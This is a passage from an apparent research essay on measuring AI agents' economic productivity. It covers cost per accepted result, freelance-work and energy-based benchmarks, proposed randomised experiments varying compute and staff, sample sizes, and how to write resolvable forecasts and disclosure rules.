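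v(m, p) = C / R

where C is the average cost of one attempt and R is the probability that the attempt succeeds. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds half the time, a correct result costs $4 on average. If the model can never solve the problem, R is 0 and the cost is infinite.

By this measure, the model with the cheapest tokens can be expensive. Erol and colleagues compared models from 2024 and early 2025, assuming that a firm would use a human expert whenever that cost less. The expected cost of solving a competition mathematics problem was $15.33 with a small Llama model and $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini, which cost more per token but solved far more problems. The Llama model was over 20 times cheaper than o3-mini for adding two-digit numbers.

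The formula leaves out the cost of checking whether an answer is correct. When that cost is high, a firm can gain much more from a more reliable model than from cheaper compute. Suppose a firm spends $30 of staff time checking each $2 attempt. At a success rate of 50%, each accepted result costs ($2 + $30)/0.5 = $64. If compute becomes ten times cheaper, the cost falls only to $60.40. If a better model instead succeeds 80% of the time at the original compute price, the cost falls to $40.

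METR's guide to measures of ability describes human-relative cost, which is what a person charges to reach a given score divided by what the agent costs to reach it. If a person charges $200 and the agent costs $8, the ratio is 25. METR notes that this ratio still works when agents beat people at every level of spending, whereas an expenditure horizon requires a budget at which people catch up with agents.

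The compute needed per accepted result, at a fixed standard, becomes a less informative measure as agents approach perfect reliability. When a model's success rate rises from 90% to 99%, this measure falls by only 9%, though failures fall by nine-tenths. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* describes two hypothetical engineers who would judge such progress differently. One checks an agent's code every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be right. Success can't exceed 100%, so this engineer eventually sees little difference between the best model and a cheaper one. The other wants agents to complete ever longer tasks and keeps benefiting from the most powerful models, because task length has no such ceiling.

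### Cheaper old jobs and newly possible ones

Neither kind of measure can replace the other. A hypothetical firm has 100 invoices to process and 10 designs to produce each week. In the first year, agents process each invoice for $10 but can't produce an acceptable design, so the firm pays people $500 per design. A year later, a new model processes an invoice for $2 and produces an acceptable design for $150.

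| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices, by agents | $1,000 | $200 |
| Designs | $5,000, by people | $1,500, by agents |
| Total cost | $6,000 | $1,700 |
| Jobs done by agents | 100 | 110 |
| Average cost of an agent's job | $10 | $15.45 |

The average cost of an agent's job rose by more than half, although every job became cheaper for the firm. The number of agents' jobs grew by only 10%. Neither number reflects the $4,300 fall in the firm's weekly costs.

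Counted separately, cheaper invoices save the firm $800 and the newly possible designs save $3,500. If invoices cost less because each takes less compute, the $800 saving is equivalent to having five times as many chips for that job. No number of chips running the old model would have achieved the saving on designs. Combining both jobs in one index of agents' prices would require an infinite price for designs in the first year. Using the human price instead, $500 in this example, solves the problem. Erol and colleagues do this when they include an expert among the available options.

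According to METR, measuring the cost of reaching a fixed score would be enough if new models only made existing results cheaper. But there is some reason to think new models also reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached on any budget. McFadyen and colleagues likewise attribute most of the gains between model generations in their tests to greater reach and reliability, and less to efficiency.

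### The Remote Labor Index

The growth in what agents can do has been especially clear on a benchmark of freelance work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had completed, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, including animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

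An agent gets the client's instructions and files and must deliver the finished work. Three people then compare the result with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

| Date | Best result | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
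| Mid-2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The middle result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the last from Anthropic. In Anthropic's comparison, the previous version, Fable 5.1, completed 17.9% of the projects and cost 25% more per token. Running more copies of Fable 5.1 is unlikely to have closed that gap.

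Some of the increase up to mid-2026 came from giving agents more resources in tests. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a GPU. It also added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. Like larger token budgets, these additions make progress look faster than it would if resources had stayed the same.

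Agents can become able to do more jobs before they become the cheaper choice. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5. If every attempt had used the full $150, each accepted project would have cost about $950 at the 15.8% success rate, compared with an average human price of $633. The true cost was lower because most attempts stayed under the limit, and a client could also save money by giving agents only the kinds of project they usually complete. Even so, a higher automation rate doesn't translate directly into cheaper work. At $150 per attempt and a 41.3% success rate, each accepted project would cost about $360.

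Counting every project equally also ignores differences in value. The projects that Manus completed in 2025 were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%, about half its automation rate. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculate "autoflation", which is how much less the whole set would cost if clients used the cheapest acceptable worker, human or AI, for each project. This measure handles newly possible work sensibly, because a project counts at its human price until an agent can do it for less.

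Human judges are still essential to these results. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match people's average acceptance rate for four earlier models, about 3.3%. It then put GPT-5.5's acceptance rate at 17.9%, although people had accepted only 6.25% of its work. One of GPT-5.5's convincing pictures of a bathroom came from an image generator and didn't match the crude 3D model delivered with it, which a judge could notice only by opening the model. The AI judge would have shown a more than fivefold improvement from the earlier models to GPT-5.5, when the actual improvement was less than twofold.

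Success rates on the projects also didn't fall as the human completion time rose. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music. A time horizon therefore describes this kind of work poorly.

The index leaves out projects that involve talking to a client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to correlate with real usefulness, but they note that its tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole profession. The index also doesn't measure how much freelance work agents actually do, so a model's score could rise from 2.5% to 41.3% before any client had used it.

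### Value per unit of energy

Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) tried to measure output and input together in *Joules-to-GDP*. They ran AI agents on 220 tasks from 44 occupations and measured the energy their processors and memory used. If an AI judge rated a result at least as good as a human expert's, they valued it at the expert's hours multiplied by the occupation's median wage. Worse results counted as zero. They subtracted the cost of running the agent and divided by the energy used. Energy has an advantage over dollars as a measure of input because it doesn't change when a provider changes its prices.

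The most capable of the five models, GLM 5.2, produced $72 of net value per task. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, produced 56% as much with 23% of the energy, or about 2.5 times the value per joule. A firm that is short of power could get more value from the smaller model if it has plenty of tasks that both can do, but this advantage doesn't extend to tasks that only GLM 5.2 can do.

The dollar values depend on what the expert could have done without the agent. When Zeinali and colleagues compared GLM 5.2 with experts who used AI, its value per joule fell by 70%, although its work was the same. The assisted experts took about 23% less time, and GLM 5.2 matched their work about half as often. Value per joule could therefore fall as people get better tools, even while agents improve.

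The AI judge is another weakness. It agreed with human experts on 23 of the 32 results both assessed, and experience with freelance projects suggests that such judges can score newer models too highly. The energy figures leave out cooling and the building's other energy use, and the cost figures leave out the time people would spend on review.

One of their experiments comes close to measuring output per compute doubling, because it keeps the model fixed and changes only the hardware. Running Qwen3.6-27B on eight H100 chips instead of one cut the time per task by 22% and used 3.24 times the energy, for nearly the same value per task. If the number of tasks in progress stayed the same, the eight chips would finish about 1.3 times as many tasks an hour, which is an elasticity of output to compute of about 0.12. But this model fits on one chip, so with enough tasks waiting, a firm could run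 a separate copy on each of the eight chips and finish about eight times as many tasks as with one.

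## Tests that would tell the positions apart

Eight chips running the same model can finish about 1.3 times as many tasks as one chip, or about eight times as many, depending on whether they share tasks or take separate ones. A figure for output per compute doubling therefore isn't much use without a description of how the firm used the extra compute and what else changed. Anyone who measures it should keep the following conditions the same, or report how they changed:

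| Condition | How a change could distort the result |
|---|---|
| Model version | A better model gets more done on the same chips |
| Harness | Better tools raise output, and wasteful ones can hide real returns |
| Mix of tasks | A run of easy jobs looks like a high return |
| Quality standard | Reviewers who accept worse work raise the count of finished jobs |
| Permissions | Agents that wait less for approval get more done on the same chips |
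| Staff time | Extra hours of directing and checking look like a gain from compute |
| Compute for experiments | More experiments can produce a gain that seems to come from more agents |

Staff time is measured in hours because headcount doesn't change when ten people stay late to review twice as many drafts. METR also recommends telling both agents and people what their budget is and how their work will be scored. Two firms that use the same model and the same average number of tokens per task could still get different returns if one gives every task an equal number and the other gives harder tasks more.

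For AI research, the last row of the table can greatly change the answer. Suppose a laboratory uses 20% of its compute to run agents and 80% for experiments. If it doubles only the compute for agents and output rises by 10%, the elasticity of output to agent compute is 0.14. But total compute rose by only 20%, so the elasticity to total compute is 0.52. We can't use either number to predict how much output would rise if the laboratory doubled the compute for both agents and experiments.

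The choice of tasks also matters. In its expenditure-horizon study, METR (2026) wanted a problem that the model's developer had not trained on, that other agents had not already worked on, and whose later solutions the agent did not know. These aims conflict for public problems, because the model is more likely to have seen the later solutions if the starting point is old, but a recent starting point may already contain agents' work. A firm's private backlog avoids most of this conflict.

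### Doubling compute and staff separately

Past data haven't settled whether compute can replace staff, since *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports two estimates that support opposite answers. An experiment could provide better evidence by deliberately varying each input.

A company would start with teams that direct agents on similar work, and keep the model, harness and permissions the same throughout the experiment. It would randomly assign each team to one of four groups: normal compute and staff, doubled compute, doubled staff, or both doubled. All the teams would take real jobs from queues far longer than they could finish. The company would shuffle the queues beforehand and have teams take jobs in order, because a team with more compute might otherwise choose different work.

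Reviewers who don't know which group produced a result would judge it against a written standard, and the company would check the results for faults again some months later. Output would be the total value of the accepted jobs, using values the company set before the experiment began. The company should also record how much compute each team uses. If teams leave half their normal allocation idle, doubling it will not increase output, whatever the returns to agents.

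The positions then make different predictions:

| Position | Double compute | Double staff | Double both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output scales with compute | +100% | about 0% | +100% |
| Compute and staff are complements | +33% | +33% | +100% |
| Returns fall off: everyone works on one problem | +10% | +18% | +28% |
| Returns fall off: a queue of fresh problems | +78% | +22% | +100% |

The complements row uses the earlier formula with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The last two rows use the earlier apple-tree example, for a team that spends $1,000 on agents and $1,000 on people. With fresh problems, every extra agent or person starts on an untouched tree.

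Doubling both inputs gives +100% in three of the four rows, so a company whose chips and staff grow together learns little about which position is right. The groups where only one input doubles are much more informative, though a result of +78% from compute would be hard to tell from +100%. To separate proportional scaling from falling returns, the company also needs teams that spend the whole experiment on one hard problem. A small gain in those teams would count against forecasts in which a huge number of agents speeds up a single line of research, but not against forecasts that expect proportional returns only across separate jobs.

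The first row assumes that agents do nearly all the production. If people make half of a team's output by hand, doubling the agents' output raises the total by only 50%, even if the agents' output scales perfectly with compute. The company should either choose jobs that agents mostly do or count human and agent output separately.

To test permissions, a third arm would let some teams' agents start computations and make low-risk code changes without asking. Half of these teams would have normal compute and half would have doubled compute. The company could limit the danger by using isolated copies of its systems that it can restore. In the earlier example, an agent worked for ten minutes and then waited five for a reply, so removing the waits would give it 50% more working time with the same chips and staff.

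If permissions limit output, loosening them should also raise the return to compute. Where people are already answering requests as fast as they can, doubling the chips adds nothing under the old rules but could add up to 100% under the new ones. If compute alone limits output, doubling it should add about 100% under either set of rules. The later check for faults is especially important in this arm, because agents with fewer restrictions may complete more work but break more things.

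### How many teams it would take

Output varies a great deal from week to week, so a small experiment could easily miss a large effect. The number of team-weeks needed in each arm, where a team-week is one team's work for one week, is

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of weekly output, and δ is the gap, also in logarithms, between the two effects the experiment has to tell apart. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80%.

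Elasticities of 1 and 0.5 give gains of 100% and 41%, so the gap δ is ln(2) − ln(1.41), or about 0.35. If σ is 1, a typical team-week is above or below the usual level by a factor of about 2.7, and the formula gives about 130 team-weeks per arm to distinguish the two gains.

A larger dose of compute reduces this number quickly:

| Compute, relative to normal | Output if elasticity is 1 | Output if elasticity is 0.5 | Team-weeks per arm |
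|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times | 1.4 times | 130 |
| 4 times | 4 times | 2 times | 33 |
| 16 times | 16 times | 4 times | 8 |

Each further doubling widens the gap by the same amount, and the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. The formula slightly underestimates the required size when samples are tiny, so the last row should be a few more than eight.

Large doses have a drawback, though. A team with 16 times the compute needs up to 16 times as many jobs to use it. A poor return at that level could reflect the limits on parallel work that Epoch AI describes, even if the first doubling would have brought nearly +100%. The company could test several doses to see where returns fall. It could also cut some teams to a quarter of their normal compute, which requires no new chips. But a test that only reduces the number of drafts would reveal a shortage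 of reviewers less clearly.

Distinguishing a compute effect of +100% from one of +33%, the effects predicted in the first two rows, takes about 95 team-weeks per arm. Distinguishing a staff effect of +33% from zero takes about 190. Showing directly that the inputs strengthen each other is far harder, because two separate gains of 33% multiply to 78%, which is close to the 100% that the complements example predicts. Detecting that difference would take about 2,260 team-weeks in each of the four groups. A company should therefore plan to compare the separate effects of compute and staff, unless it can afford much larger increases in both.

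These numbers assume that team-weeks are independent, which they won't be if the same teams appear every week. If half of the variation comes from lasting differences between teams, a 13-week experiment that keeps each team in one arm would need about 70 teams per arm. If each team instead alternates between normal and doubled compute, the lasting differences cancel, and ten teams over 14 weeks would be enough. Alternating works less well if jobs started in one week finish in the next. The staff arms still need separate teams because a company can't add and remove staff every other week.

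Teams can also affect each other. If they all send code to the same reviewers, the teams with doubled compute will lengthen the wait for the comparison teams. The comparison teams will then finish less, which makes compute look more valuable than it is. Each team needs its own reviewers, or at least a guaranteed share of the shared reviewers' time.

### Why trials of AI assistance have become hard to run

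In its July study, METR wrote that an experiment comparing people with and without AI help would be very informative but difficult to organise. It had already begun such a trial in August 2025, with a larger pool of developers and the latest tools, but reported in February that the trial was giving an unreliable signal of how much AI helped (METR, 2026).

The main problem was that many more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the estimated speed-up too low. For example, if AI halves the working time of 50 developers and saves 50 others no time, the average saving is 25%. If four-fifths of the first group decline, 60 developers remain, and their average saving is about 8%.

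METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who was willing to join. Its records of time per task were unreliable for some developers, because it is hard to assign hours to each task when a person runs several agents at once. Among newly recruited developers, tasks took an estimated 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Because of who had stayed away, this result is weak evidence about developers in general.

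Asking people how much AI helps them is easier, but the answers are unreliable. METR cites self-reported gains of about 4x for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model and about 2x in its own work, and notes that both reports come with strong caveats.

The crossed experiment avoids several of these problems. Nobody has to work without AI, so developers have less reason to refuse. The participants are employees on their usual salaries. The company counts accepted work per team-week, so it doesn't matter that one person's jobs overlap.

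This test would have its own problems. A team with normal compute might borrow tokens from a friend in another group or pay for a personal account. Managers would also have to stop sending chips to the projects they think most promising, at least for a while, which is a real drawback. The expense needn't stop a large laboratory. If a ten-person team normally uses $600 of agent work per person each day, the figure OpenAI reports for its median researcher, doubling it would cost another $30,000 a week, or $2.1 million for seventy such weeks.

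### When compute changes by accident

Researchers can sometimes learn from a natural experiment. A useful one changes how much compute some teams have, for a reason unrelated to their performance, without changing the model or staff.

Outages are common and usually unexpected, but teams can postpone work until they end. Suppose a team normally completes 20 jobs a day, or 100 a week. During a one-day outage it completes only four, then makes up 12 of the missing 16 later that week. Its output falls by 80% for the day but by only 4% for the week. Even the right figure over the right period would measure the loss from having no agents, which may differ greatly from the gain from doubling their number.

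Rate limits are more promising. When a provider lowers its customers' weekly token limit, heavy users lose compute and light users don't. One could compare customers whose usual consumption was just above the new limit with those just below it, before and after the change. Heavy users will drop their least valuable jobs first, so their output may barely fall. The size of that fall is a fair measure of what the lost tokens were worth to them, but not of what lighter users would gain from more tokens. The comparison fails if the heavy users move to another provider.

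Price cuts can test the effect of using more compute. Suppose customers who get a price cut use 60% more tokens and complete 20% more accepted work than similar customers whose contracts fix the old price. The implied elasticity of output with respect to tokens is ln(1.2) / ln(1.6), or about 0.39. This estimate is right only if the price cut raises output solely by increasing token use. If the provider lowers the price of an old model on the day it launches a new one, some customers will also switch models, and the estimate will combine the effect of more tokens with the effect of switching.

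The closest natural event to a doubling is the opening of a data centre, because a company can add a great deal of compute in a week but can't train hundreds of new employees in that time. But companies know the opening date in advance, so they may save up jobs for it, and they usually give the new chips to favoured projects. Where chips arrive in batches and most teams have to wait anyway, the company could avoid this favouritism by drawing the order at random, then compare teams that have received their share with those still waiting. This would cost much less than setting compute aside for an experiment.

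OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 were closer to an experiment on permissions, because the August rule changed what researchers could do with the company's chips while the number of chips barely changed. Comparing each team's accepted work before and after the rule would show how much output the company lost.

Naam proposes a test using what he calls a natural experiment in data newly released by Anthropic. He has published his predictions about it, along with measures of agent teamwork that he thinks people should track. Committing to predictions in advance is valuable because it is easy to find a pattern in company data afterwards and call it confirmation. The data could test his view that parallel agents add more speed than ability only if the number of agents changed while the model stayed the same. The data would also need to include how long agents take on problems that a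 small group can also solve, and how many problems a large group solves that a small group can't, even with more time. If the larger groups used a newer model, an improvement in either result would be weak evidence about parallel work.

### Writing a forecast that someone can resolve

Two well-informed people could look at the same company in 2029 and disagree about the answer to the forecasting question "Will AI labour scale with compute rather than headcount by the end of 2028?" One could cite a tenfold rise in agent-workdays, while the other could cite the engineers the company was still hiring.

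Even a test with a numerical threshold can depend on who judges the result, as Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" shows. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the company's policy as requiring progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI doing research, rather than to more compute or other inputs, and judges could differ on what is plausible. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, read the public version of that assessment and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

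Terms such as "productivity" are also ambiguous. Redwood Research estimates that a forecast of "fivefold productivity" could mean research moves five times as fast if it refers to research overall, but only twice as fast if it refers to how fast staff work.

A better version of the opening question would read:

*Consider randomised experiments that first publish results between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028 and meet these conditions:*

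- *the organisers published their design before the experiment began;*
- *some teams had at least twice the inference compute of comparison teams for eight weeks or more;*
- *all teams used the same model version, harness and permissions, and drew on the same mix of tasks;*
- *average staff hours per team differed by less than 5%;*
- *reviewers who did not know the assignments judged the work by one standard.*

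*In the experiment with the most team-weeks, will the estimated rise in accepted output per doubling of compute be at least 70%? If there is no such experiment, the question is void.*

The 70% threshold is roughly midway between gains of 41% and 100% on a logarithmic scale. With 130 independent team-weeks per arm and the spread assumed earlier, if the true gain were 100%, the experiment's estimate would fall below 70% about one time in ten. If the true gain were 41%, the estimate would be 70% or more about one time in 14.

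The experiment might not be run, in which case the question should be voided rather than resolved as "no". A forecaster might be 90% sure that output would double but see only a 10% chance of a qualifying study. If the absence of a study counted as "no", the right forecast would be 9% (90% of 10%), and readers might mistake that for doubt that output would double. The chance that someone publishes a study should be a separate question.

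A matching question for headcount could be whether doubling staff, with compute fixed, raises output by less than 15%, about midway between zero and the +33% of the complements example. Only a "yes" to both questions would support the claim that output scales with compute rather than headcount.

### What companies would need to publish

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI is taking over AI research and what follows from it. Several would supply the inputs for estimating returns. Companies would track how many researchers they have, how those researchers spend their time, how they divide their compute, what share of research spending goes to capital, and what they permit their AI systems to do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider the figures on headcount, compute and spending relatively easy to collect. Records of researchers'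 time take more work, and randomised comparisons of people and AI take much more.

Spending shares can help estimate how strongly output responds to compute relative to staff. By the same reasoning as Cunningham's rule for spending on agents, if a company spends 60% of its research budget on compute and 40% on staff, the elasticity of its output to compute should be about 1.5 times the elasticity to staff. A chip shortage breaks this rule too, so anyone publishing a share should also say whether teams were waiting for chips.

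In their September paper, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report their spending in a standard form to outside auditors as well as officials, and that governments pay for independent measurement. They also warn that past estimates of how much progress comes from extra research effort may be too high, because compute grew quickly over the same period.

To get around this, companies would have to record inputs and results often enough to catch sudden changes:

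- compute used by each team each week, divided between agents and experiments;
- hours that staff spent directing agents, checking their work and producing work themselves;
- the dates on which the company changed a model, a harness or a permission;
- accepted work of each type, the standard it met, and faults that people found later;
- jobs still waiting, for an agent or for a reviewer.

The last item would help show which input is scarce. Finished drafts piling up would suggest a shortage of reviewers, and approved jobs piling up before any agent starts them would suggest a shortage of compute.

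Companies have commercial reasons to keep such records private. The March proposal suggests confidential reporting to governments, possibly with industry-wide totals published for everyone else. Totals would protect individual companies, but they would hide the differences between teams and weeks that make an estimate possible. For example, if one laboratory doubles its compute in March and another in June, the industry total rises smoothly.

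An outside evaluator with access to the records could do the analysis and publish only the result. METR had a similar arrangement when it assessed Anthropic, which made redactions but left METR free to share its overall conclusions about risk. If an evaluator reported that doubling agent compute raised accepted output by 80%, with an interval from 50% to 115%, and listed the test conditions, rivals would learn very little about how the company being tested trains its models.
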